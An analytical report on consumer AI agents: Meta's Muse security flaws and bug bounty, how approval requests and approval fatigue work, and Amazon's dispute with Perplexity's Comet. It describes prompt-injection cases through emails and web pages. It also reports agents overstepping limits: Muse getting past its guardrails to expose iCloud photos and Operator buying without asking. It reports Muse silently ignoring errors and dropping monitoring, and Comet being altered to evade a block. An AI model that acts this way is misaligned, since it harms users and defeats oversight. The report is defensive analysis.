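Several layers protect better when they miss different attacks. If the classifiers, the model and Sentinel each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, one attack in 1,000 would get through. But the classifiers and the model both judge the same text, so wording that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. If the model missed every attack that the classifiers missed, and Sentinel still stopped nine in ten of those, one in 100 would get through. Sentinel's misses should be less closely related to theirs to the extent that it applies fixed rules to the action itself.

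Some attacks don't need an outgoing action, so Sentinel would have nothing to stop. A malicious email could cause Muse to write in its summary that the user's bank has a new telephone number, and the user might then call the attacker. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answers among the less serious results of prompt injection, and the Rule of Two isn't meant to prevent those.

### What Meta's own staff found

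Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company delayed Muse in April 2026 to make it more secure. He said the extra work had brought the product to "the minimum bar" for release, Arab News reported. He also said it was impossible to promise there would never be a mistake.

Meta employees had mixed results with Muse in the week of its launch, according to internal posts that Reuters saw. One had used it to arrange travel on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia and found it so helpful that it became "the third participant". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, kept getting logged out, sometimes several times within a few minutes. Another employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without reporting them, and sometimes turned off the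 monitoring for no apparent reason.

Isolating the virtual machine doesn't help with failures like these. A user who thinks Muse is watching for tickets will stop looking, and may not find out it failed until the tickets are gone.

According to a more serious post, Muse got around its guardrails and exposed personal photos from iCloud after someone asked it to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. The published account mentions no attacker, so guardrails built to withstand malicious emails also have to work when the agent is only trying to finish an ordinary task. Meta did not comment on the incidents, and the posts don't show how common they are.

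Meta's engineers had also found weaknesses in the isolation of the virtual machines a few weeks before launch. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that at least one could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. An attacker who escapes from one virtual machine may also be able to reach other users' machines, so such a flaw undermines the layer meant to limit the damage to one person.

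UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch*, which summarises Koebler's report, says the problem reached Mark Zuckerberg and security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it in time. An unnamed source at Meta thought the fix was rushed and said many leading engineers believed a major data breach was inevitable. This is one person's account of colleagues' views, and urgent repairs before a big launch are not unusual. The engineers also found these flaws before any customer had used the product.

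Arab News reports that major technical and security incidents inside Meta have risen by 40% from last year, and that the time staff spend dealing with them has risen by 70%. It attributes the increase to a surge in AI-driven coding and problems with agents.

### Two flaws reported in September

People downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, by one estimate, and outside researchers soon reported flaws. On 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed one in the Mac app. Malicious software already running on a Mac could have taken control of the user's Muse, according to Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*. Meta fixed the app within a day.

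This flaw was in the app that users instruct Muse through, outside the virtual machine. Safeguards inside the machine can do little to stop an intruder who has taken over the app, because the intruder's requests look like the user's own. Columbus also found that companies' security teams had no central way to see what Muse could access. So a business whose employees connect their work email may not know which of its data the agent can read.

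Four days later, The Information reported a flaw that Meta had not disclosed. An attacker could have used it to get into a user's virtual machine and reach the emails and files there, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. An outside researcher had reported the flaw to Meta, which first rated it SEV-2, the third-highest of five severity levels.

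A Meta spokesperson said the company had since lowered the rating to SEV-3 because the original rating was a mistake, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. The attack worked only if the user clicked "allow" on a request that included a security notice. Meta responded by making such notices clearer and more prominent.

The lower rating is reasonable if nearly everyone who sees the notice refuses. But even if 95% refused, an attacker who showed the request to 10,000 users would get into 500 virtual machines. People who have seen many requests may also develop approval fatigue and click "allow" without reading. Meta can probably count how many users click "allow" on warnings of this type, which would show how much protection the warnings provide.

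### The bug bounty record

Meta runs a bug bounty for Muse, rewarding people who report security flaws to the company privately. The programme was private before launch and opened to everyone on 8 September. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, Meta disclosed on 2 November that it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions. About one submission in ten was valid, and the average award was nearly $19,000. Meta described five of the findings.

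| Award | Weakness | What it put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | A login check on test machines, about four months before launch | Conversations and access tokens of Meta's employees and engineers |
| $90,000 | Prompt injection through a web page | Actions that Muse's safeguards should have blocked |
| $90,000 | A filter that hides one-time passcodes in email | The passcodes |
| $50,000 | The Android app | Possibly the user's login credentials |
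| $1,000 | The Mac app | The app's privileges, if the attacker already had access to the computer |

These five account for $531,000, or 44% of the total. The other 59 earned about $11,000 each on average, so most of them were probably less serious. The most expensive flaw was a conventional programming error that a better language model would not have prevented. eWEEK notes that Meta hasn't disclosed how many test machines the flaw exposed, what the access tokens could be used for, or whether Meta cancelled them.

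Readers can't tell from the number of findings whether Muse is safer than dots or Google's Tasks. Higher awards attract more researchers, who find more flaws, so a seller that offered no awards might have no flaws to report. The findings are more useful as a check on Meta's design, because outsiders found weaknesses in several separate parts of the system, including the apps, the filters and the defences against prompt injection.

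Meta says it has corrected all the weaknesses, and that its classifiers now detect the web-page attack and 100 variations of it. Those variations are all versions of one known attack, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifiers will handle a new one. If the variations were instead a random sample of the attacks Muse will encounter, we could be 95% confident that the classifiers miss fewer than 3% of those attacks.

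No independent tester has confirmed the result, and Meta did not publish a false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifiers flag by mistake. If the rate were 1%, a user who receives 1,000 harmless emails a month would have ten flagged, and might start to ignore the warnings.

On 24 November, after Meta's disclosure, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that independent researchers had found another chain of flaws. Meta had patched the flaws before the researchers published.

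This record arguably reflects well on Meta, which explained its design in detail, paid people to attack it, and fixed the Mac app within a day. A seller with no published flaws may not have looked for them. But researchers were still finding serious problems in November, so Muse probably has more that nobody has reported. A bounty also doesn't guarantee that someone who finds a flaw will report it, because stealing $200 from each of 2,800 people, one for every thousand early downloads, would bring in $560,000, nearly twice the top award.

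Altman advised users of ChatGPT agent to grant it only the access a task requires. Doing the same with Muse reduces a user's exposure to undiscovered flaws. For Atlas, OpenAI recommends keeping the agent signed out of websites when the task doesn't need an account.

### Privacy from Meta

None of these safeguards keeps a user's data from Meta, because the virtual machine runs on Meta's computers. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta vice president David Singleton told Wired that company policy forbids staff to look inside the machine, but that Meta technically could. Users therefore have to trust Meta and its employees to follow that policy.

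Some information also leaves the virtual machine in normal use. Muse has to send text to the main model, and it sends Meta technical data about how the system is running. By default, Meta may use people's queries to its models, but they can turn this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Those queries may include text from people who have never used Muse. Users can also opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models, and Meta says it does not share their conversations or the contents of their virtual machines with its advertising systems.

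Meta has promised a more private version, Muse Confidential VM, before the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. Singleton said it would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. According to AI Central, Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the encrypted messaging service Signal, is designing it. Meta also said it would publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but at launch it gave no dates for either.

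As of early December 2026, the encrypted version does not appear to have shipped. When it does, the auditors will need to examine the connection to the main model as well as the virtual machine, because text that leaves an encrypted machine needs its own protection. Encryption also won't protect users from a malicious email, since Muse will have to decrypt and read it like any other.

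## When an agent must ask its user first

When no policy covers an action that Muse proposes, Sentinel asks the user. Dots, Claude Duet and OpenAI's older agents also rely on approval requests. A request helps only if the agent makes it at the right moment and the user notices any problem with the action. OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents ask, but it is much harder to find out how often users notice these problems.

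### What each agent may do

OpenAI based its rules for Operator on how much harm an action could do and how easy it would be to undo. In OpenAI's example, Operator could search for a pair of shoes and go to the checkout page without asking the user, but it had to stop and ask before completing the purchase, because buying the wrong pair would inconvenience the user. OpenAI ruled out some tasks altogether, such as buying and selling shares.

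Later agents follow the same pattern with different limits. The table draws on OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent. The rules for dots come from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026), Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* and Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. The rules for Duet come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) and International Business Times Australia.

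| | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Dots (December 2026) | Claude Duet (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does unasked | Browses, reads connected sources and writes reports, once it has a task | Reads permitted sources and saves private notes, even without a task | Monitors connected apps, prepares briefings and drafts messages |
| Needs approval | Purchases, emails and other actions that change something outside the chat | Purchases, use of a saved login, password changes, permanent deletions; emails, if the user wants to approve them | Sensitive messages, signatures and deletions; payments and new accounts, every time |
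| Needs the user to watch or take over | Browser work in an email or bank account | A biometric check, such as a fingerprint, for purchases with ChatGPT Wallet | Typing passwords into a separate form |
| Refuses or cannot do even with approval | Bank transfers, gambling, purchases of regulated goods | During background research: sending messages, changing content through plugins, controlling a browser | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, entering someone else's account |

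Other limits have largely replaced the requirement that users watch their agents work. When ChatGPT agent used its visual browser in an email or bank account, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI called this watch mode, and it lasted until the end of the task. Dots couldn't work under such a rule, since people use them to get things done while busy with something else.

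For background research, OpenAI limits the dot's tools instead. In OpenAI's example, a dot finds that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper and reads the shop's price-match policy, but starts the refund request only after the user approves. Users can write custom rules that give a dot more or less freedom, but neither these rules nor the dot itself can lift the limits on background research, according to Search Engine Journal. Unlike Summer Yue's safeguard, the limits therefore don't depend on the model retaining an instruction.

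Background research can still influence what a dot does later. For example, if a dot reads a malicious email and saves a misleading note, the note could affect a later task in which it can use the browser. The usual safety checks apply to that task, but the user may no longer be able to tell where the idea came from.

Anthropic's rules for Duet are clear about payments but less clear about messages. International Business Times Australia reported that Duet asks before sending messages, while Help Net Security reported that it asks only before sending "potentially sensitive messages". Under the narrower rule, Duet might confirm a meeting without asking. A small-business owner should find out which rule applies before connecting an account that customers write to.

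A business owner must approve each purchase that Duet makes through the payment service Link, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*. Duet can also issue refunds to the owner's customers through Stripe. Refunds cost the business money too, but it is unclear whether they count as payments that the owner must approve each time.

Some permissions date from before the user had an agent. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings for when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act in it. Dots share these permissions with ChatGPT, and apps connected to Claude carry over to Duet. Someone who connected a mailbox last year to ask occasional questions about it may therefore have given the same access to an agent that works overnight.

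### Requests inside and outside the model

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation, so whether it asked depended on the model's own behaviour. The same model also read web pages written by strangers, and an attack that took control of it could make it skip the approval request. In one test, OpenAI used planted instructions to try to make the agent fetch private data and send it out. The model resisted 67% of these attacks, compared with 75% for the newer version of Operator. The test left out the product's other defences, such as automated monitors.

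Users allow or refuse Duet's actions on an approval card, which Anthropic puts outside the model, so a claim on a web page that the user has already agreed can't approve a payment. A separate automated check, also outside the model, compares each action with what the user wanted. This check can make mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that its screening of outgoing messages may miss sensitive information or flag harmless text.

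A refusal that depends on training can fail. In OpenAI's test, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while the newer version of Operator had refused 98%. So the agent may sometimes carry out a task that OpenAI lists as forbidden. It is unclear whether Anthropic enforces Duet's ban on trading securities through training or in the harness.

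Approval requests also give attackers something to imitate. Anthropic warns that criminals could copy the form in which Duet's users enter passwords. The real form appears only inside the Claude app or on claude.ai, during a sign-in the user started. A user who is used to quick requests from an agent may not check where a new one came from.

### How often agents ask

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. According to OpenAI's system card of January 2025, the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it. At that rate, in a test of this size, it would have taken roughly 50 actions without asking as required.

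In early 2025, the AI agent Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without first asking him to approve the purchase. He had asked for cheap eggs, so he was probably the ideal person to notice a bad price, but he had no chance to refuse it.

From the available figures, OpenAI appears to have since improved most on payments. The GPT-5.5 figures come from *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi's review of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

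| Agent or model | All actions that need a request | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, first version | 90.8% | – | – |
| Operator, newer version | 92.1% | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The figures in the first column have changed little. If 100 of a user's actions in a month need approval, an agent that asks 94% of the time fails to ask about six of them, compared with nine at 91%. OpenAI says that 91.0% understates how often ChatGPT agent asked, because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. The GPT-5.5 test may also have used different tasks, so the three-point difference is only a rough measure of progress.

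It makes sense to concentrate on payments, where an agent's failure to ask can cost the most. But thezvi worries that good results on known dangers may not carry over to untested ones. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, its mistakes included setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. That mistake could have done more harm than the egg purchase, even though a reminder is neither a payment nor a high-stakes message.

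Operator made 13 mistakes in those 100 tasks. The user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI classed the other five as hard to reverse or possibly severe. These were the reminder, an email to the wrong person, a wrong food order and two bulk removals of email labels. At that rate, someone who gives an agent 300 tasks a month would see about 15 such mistakes a month. The sample was small, though, and the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

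ChatGPT agent also passed all eight of OpenAI's manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because an agent with a 30% chance of failing each test would still pass all eight about one time in 17.

Recall doesn't penalise needless requests. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its user would soon stop reading them. To show that its agent asks at the right times, a seller would also need to publish the share of requests that were unnecessary. OpenAI did measure a similar problem, needless refusals. Operator passed 55% of the checks for these in one test, while GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model at the time, passed 90%.

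### Whether the user notices

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If an agent asks in 92% of the cases where it should, users have to catch about 98% of the mistakes it shows them for the risk to fall that much. If they caught half, the risk would fall by 46%. OpenAI doesn't explain in its system card how it arrived at 90%, but the estimate seems to depend on users being very attentive.

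Which mistakes a user can catch depends on what the confirmation request shows. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete all emails with a certain label. Operator selects them and asks whether to go ahead with the deletion. The user can confirm that the label is right but can't tell from the question whether someone filed an important message under it by mistake. Duet's approval card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients, so a user who reads the card can easily spot a wrong address.

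Even a complete approval request can't reveal every mistake. A user asked to approve a $900 flight can check the date, airport and price, but would have to search again to learn whether the agent overlooked a cheaper flight. In that case, the agent would have saved the user little time.

Some evidence suggests that people tire of permission requests. Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had been skipping them altogether, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic gives Claude Code new 'auto mode'*. Anthropic introduced a mode in which a classifier checks each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones such as deleting files. These developers were experienced and understood what a deletion could do. They also approve many small steps in a long coding job, so they may tire faster than someone who gets two requests a day about groceries.

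Early impressions of dots are more favourable. Over the first few days, John Voorhees's dot asked for access to more tools as it needed them, and *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that the requests felt natural and did not annoy him. But at that stage every request is new and the user is curious about what the agent can do. Evidence that a reviewer still read every request after six months would be stronger.

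Neither example measures how often people catch an agent's mistakes. An experiment could measure this by sending people realistic approval requests over several weeks, a few of them with a wrong date or recipient. One group would get two requests a day and another 20, with the same number of planted mistakes. The difference between the shares of mistakes the two groups caught would directly measure approval fatigue. Sellers could run this test with volunteers and imaginary money, without risking anyone's account.

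### The dispute over how often to ask

Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" because "too many requests teach people to tap through them", Help Net Security reported. The company says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval. Meta had already acknowledged, in its Rule of Two, that involving a person in an agent's background work can be disruptive or ineffective. So both companies, though their products are quite different, accept that more requests don't always make an agent safer.

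On 2 December, OpenAI announced that dots had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". The company says they still check before important actions. The change is sensible if it means that a user who has approved an order for printer paper no longer has to approve the shop, delivery address and payment separately. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many requests were removed or how many mistakes followed. It refers readers to a separate system card for more about how it tests the protections.

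The hard part is deciding what a user has already permitted. Suppose a user tells a dot on Monday to accept a plumber's offer of $200, and on Thursday the plumber writes that the job will cost $350. The dot still has permission to deal with the plumber, but the user agreed only to $200. An agent that treats the first approval as covering the whole job would ask less often, but it would wrongly accept the higher price.

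Tom's Guide recommends telling a dot that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy, and that approval of one email doesn't extend to the next. It also notes that a dot can make approved purchases with a card already saved on a shop's website. ChatGPT Wallet requires a biometric check, but paying with a saved card may not, so the user needs the same spending rule for both. These rules help define what the user has agreed to, but like Yue's, they are only instructions.

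xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advises users of its agent, Grok Bot, to write narrow rules around a known action. One example is to let the agent run a particular harmless command in one folder without asking. The company warns against broad rules such as allowing everything in the browser, because websites and tools change. For passwords, verification codes and payment confirmations, Grok Bot should hand control of the computer to the user. A handover interrupts more than a request does, but the user can't complete it with a single careless tap.

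Users could also choose when an agent must ask them. Anthropic lets people who use Claude in Chrome approve each action themselves or let Claude approve actions automatically. This suits people who know how much they have to lose and how carefully they read approval requests. Others will pick the automatic setting because it is faster, or never open the settings menu, so the seller's default still matters.

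Sellers have good reason to make agents ask for approval less often, since an agent that constantly interrupts saves little time. They also have a commercial reason, because an agent that finishes a task without stopping looks more capable in a demonstration. When an agent starts asking less often, a user can't tell from that alone whether it has become better at recognising dangerous actions or just less cautious.

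### When a request is worth the interruption

Suppose an agent gets a certain kind of action wrong with probability p, and each error costs the user L. Without a request, the expected loss is p × L. With a request, the user catches a share q of the errors, so the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − q). But the user also pays the cost of an interruption, c, every time. The request reduces the total cost if

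p × L × q > c.

The agent must ask first when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss and by the chance that the user notices the error, exceeds the cost of the interruption. The table applies this rule to three actions, with invented figures. The agent makes an error 2% of the time. The user's time is worth $20 an hour, a short request takes 30 seconds of it, and checking a flight takes two minutes.

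| Action | Loss from an error | Benefit of asking an attentive user (q = 80%) | Benefit of asking a tired user (q = 10%) | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a routine calendar entry | $5 | 8 cents | 1 cent | 17 cents |
| Order groceries | $30 | 48 cents | 6 cents | 17 cents |
| Book a non-refundable flight | $900 | $14.40 | $1.80 | 67 cents |

The agent should ask about the flight whether the user is attentive or tired, and it shouldn't ask about the calendar entry in either case. It should ask about the groceries only when the user is attentive, because the request is worthwhile only if the user reads it. A tired user may spend less than 30 seconds on a request, but the interruption still breaks their concentration.

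For the flight, fatigue makes the request much less useful, but not pointless. The expected loss per booking is $18 without a request, $16.20 when a tired user is asked, and $3.60 when an attentive user is asked. A seller could truthfully advertise that its agent always asks before buying, even though asking gives the tired user very little protection.

Each request can also reduce the attention a user gives to the others. Suppose a user gets 100 calendar requests and one flight request a month, and removing the calendar requests would raise the chance that the user notices a wrong flight from 10% to 80%. The flight request would then be worth $12.60 more. Each calendar request therefore costs about 13 cents in lost attention and 17 cents in time, for a benefit of at most 8 cents. Removing low-value requests can thus make the user safer.

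The loss depends on the particular action as well as its type. If the calendar entry is for a job interview and a wrong time would cost the user $500, the benefit of asking rises to $8. Software that treats all calendar entries alike won't account for this difference. Asking only when the agent is unsure wouldn't solve the problem either, because the most accurate agent in the Princeton study was barely better than chance at telling its successes from its failures.

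Sellers can reasonably argue that better agents should ask less often. If the error rate for flights fell from 2% to 0.1%, asking an attentive user would be worth 72 cents, just above the cost of 67 cents. But the seller would need to know the error rate for that kind of action, because the average over all tasks could be much lower than the rate for bookings with several passengers or a change of airport.

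An attacker can exploit any fixed threshold. If an agent never asks about purchases below $10, a malicious website could try to trick it into making 100 purchases at $9 each, which would cost the user as much as the flight. The harness should also add up small actions and ask the user, or stop, when the total reaches a limit.

Reducing the loss from an error can remove the need to ask. Suppose the $900 flight has free cancellation for a day, and the agent reports the booking immediately. An error the user spots within the day might cost $20 in time and a higher fare on the replacement. Asking first would then be worth 32 cents, less than the 67 cents it costs. This works only if the user reads the report within the day, so an agent that also sends dozens of routine reports would need to make this one stand out.

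## Amazon's dispute with shopping agents

A shop can refuse to deal with an agent even if the user approves every purchase. Amazon sued the search company Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent in its Comet browser, and in September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store. In both cases, Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself.

### What Comet did in customers' accounts

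Comet's agent, the Assistant, works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be signed in to Amazon, and it can place orders. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Such an agent uses the same links, buttons and form fields as a person, as Educated Guesswork explains, so it can work on a site even if the site's owner doesn't want it there.

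Amazon's lawyer wrote to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October 2025 that an earlier Perplexity feature, Buy with Pro, had placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). This could make it hard for customers to return things. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms.

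Amazon noticed Comet's agent in the store in August 2025. According to Kaba, Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. He also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. But both browsers use the open-source Chromium code, and browsers built on it often describe themselves to websites in almost the same way. The quick update, if it happened as Kaba described, is therefore better evidence that Perplexity meant to evade Amazon than Comet's similarity to Chrome.

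Amazon wanted Perplexity to stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about what they could do in the store. It did not demand that Perplexity give up shopping agents, but the last demand would still allow Amazon to refuse the agents altogether. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string, the short text that identifies a browser to a website, because Amazon could have used it to recognise and block the Assistant.

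### Who enters Amazon's computers

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal anti-hacking law) and a similar California law. Under the federal law, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon counted the cost of tracing and blocking Comet as a loss. It also relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, which had kept accessing Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop.

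In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick", as MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) reported. Perplexity replied that its Assistant works for a customer who is entitled to shop at Amazon. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity also said that customers' login details stay on their own devices and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier.

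In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. It barred Perplexity from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy its copies of Amazon's data, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reported. By her reasoning, a customer can't give an agent's seller permission on the shop's behalf. The injunction never took effect because a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, paused it on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

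On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. They found that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, so they didn't need to decide whose permission counts. They read "access" as entering a computer system and held that the law applies to the person who enters. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It was therefore the customer who entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The judges found the California claim unlikely to succeed for the same reasons. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported.

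The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court alongside Mozilla and others, called this the right conclusion legally and technically. EFF argued that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

This reasoning is easiest to apply to an agent that runs in the customer's own browser. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them. Muse browses from a virtual machine on Meta's computers, and Google's agent can also use a remote browser. A shop could argue that in these cases the agent seller's computer enters its site, even though the customer gave the order, and the August ruling doesn't settle that question.

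### Where the case stands

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to FindLaw (2026). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

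Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim could survive the August ruling because an employee, unlike the Assistant, is a person. On 1 December the court dismissed parts of the lawsuit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the iPhone version reaches Amazon through Perplexity's servers, Amazon has a better argument that Perplexity itself gained access.

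As of early December 2026, no court has issued a final ruling on whether Perplexity broke the law, and no court order bars Comet from Amazon's store.

### The block on Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, Meta's AI agent. Meta declined, and on the evening of 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse without waiting for a court to act. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", which customers had agreed to.

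According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta's system does store these details but hides them from the model. Amazon has to rely on Meta's account of how well that works.

Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, also buys from other shops, letting customers order other brands' products inside the Amazon app. Amazon says the feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. By that standard, Amazon can fairly ask Muse to identify itself and to leave when a shop objects. But Buy for Me includes shops until they object, so Amazon has a weaker case when it complains that Meta did not ask first.

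Amazon is planning a product database that would combine manufacturers' information with data collected automatically from other retailers' websites, according to etailment's *Amazon plant Produktdatenbank aus fremden Shopdaten* (2026), which cites a report on an internal draft. It is unclear whether Amazon will build it.

### How a website can verify an agent

A user-agent string is easy to fake because software can send any text. A signed request is much harder to forge. The agent's seller creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a known web address. For each request, the seller's software uses the private key to compute a signature from details such as the website's name and an expiry time. The website looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the sender had the private key. A copied signature won't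 work on another website or after it expires.

At the end of 2025, ChatGPT agent was the only one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests. Signing is simpler for agents that run in the seller's cloud. Comet runs on customers' computers, where an attacker could extract a private key, so Perplexity would probably need to sign each request on its own servers.

A signature identifies the agent but doesn't show that the agent is doing what its user wants. If a malicious web page takes control of an agent through prompt injection, the agent's requests will still carry a valid signature. A shop also can't recognise an agent that doesn't sign its requests, except by guessing from its behaviour. Criminals have no reason to sign theirs, so signatures mainly reduce fraud by letting shops trust known agents and examine other automated visitors more closely.

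The same information gives a shop commercial power over agents.

| What the shop can do | How it can protect customers | How it can serve the shop's own interests |
|---|---|---|
| Record which agent placed an order | Trace repeated mistakes to one agent and alert its seller | Study how customers use a competitor's product |
| Block a particular agent | Keep out a version that attackers have taken over | Keep out a competitor |
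| Set separate terms for agents | Require an extra confirmation for expensive orders | Charge more for orders placed by agents |

If agents identified themselves, shops could also measure their reliability. Suppose 2% of the orders customers place themselves are returned as mistakes, compared with 5% of those placed by a particular agent. The shop could see the difference within weeks, even if the agent's seller published no data. It would have to compare similar products and customers, and a shop with its own agent might not judge rival agents fairly.

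A rule could require shopping agents to identify themselves but let shops refuse them only for certain reasons, such as a known security flaw. Amazon demands both identification and an unlimited right to exclude agents, so an agent that complies makes itself easier to block.

### The shop's interest and the customer's

Amazon has a reasonable security argument. Researchers at the browser maker Brave and the security company LayerX found several critical vulnerabilities in Comet between August and October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Some let attackers steal login details through prompt injection. If an attacker uses such a flaw to order goods, the customer will probably complain to Amazon first. If the agent looks like an ordinary browser, Amazon can't easily tell which other accounts are at risk.

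Privacy complaints about Comet have continued. In a proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026, two users allege that the browser sent Perplexity the full address of each page they visited, even after they had turned off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claims, according to International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*.

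Amazon also has an interest in accurate orders. Kaba wrote that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. A customer who receives three parcels instead of one may blame Amazon. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Amazon earns almost $20 billion a quarter from advertising, according to Digiday's *Amazon's auction trial puts agentic advertising's trust problem in focus*. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that more than 400 million customers had used Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, over the past year. Divided among those customers alone, the advertising income would be just under $17 a month each. The true average is lower because other people also shop at Amazon. But the income helps pay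 for the store, and Amazon might raise its prices if it lost much of it.

Jassy said outside agents had not caused Amazon's weaker-than-expected advertising results in the third quarter, according to Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*. He also said that using one was no more convenient than "coming to a retailer directly", though Amazon makes outside agents less convenient to use in its own store by blocking them.

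The customer's case starts with their undisputed right to shop at Amazon. They may ask a relative to order for them, and they may ignore every advertisement. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product does what a careful shopper would do. If shops could decide which software their customers use, they could favour their own assistants, and a customer might need a different one for each shop. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reported that Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, defended "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want".

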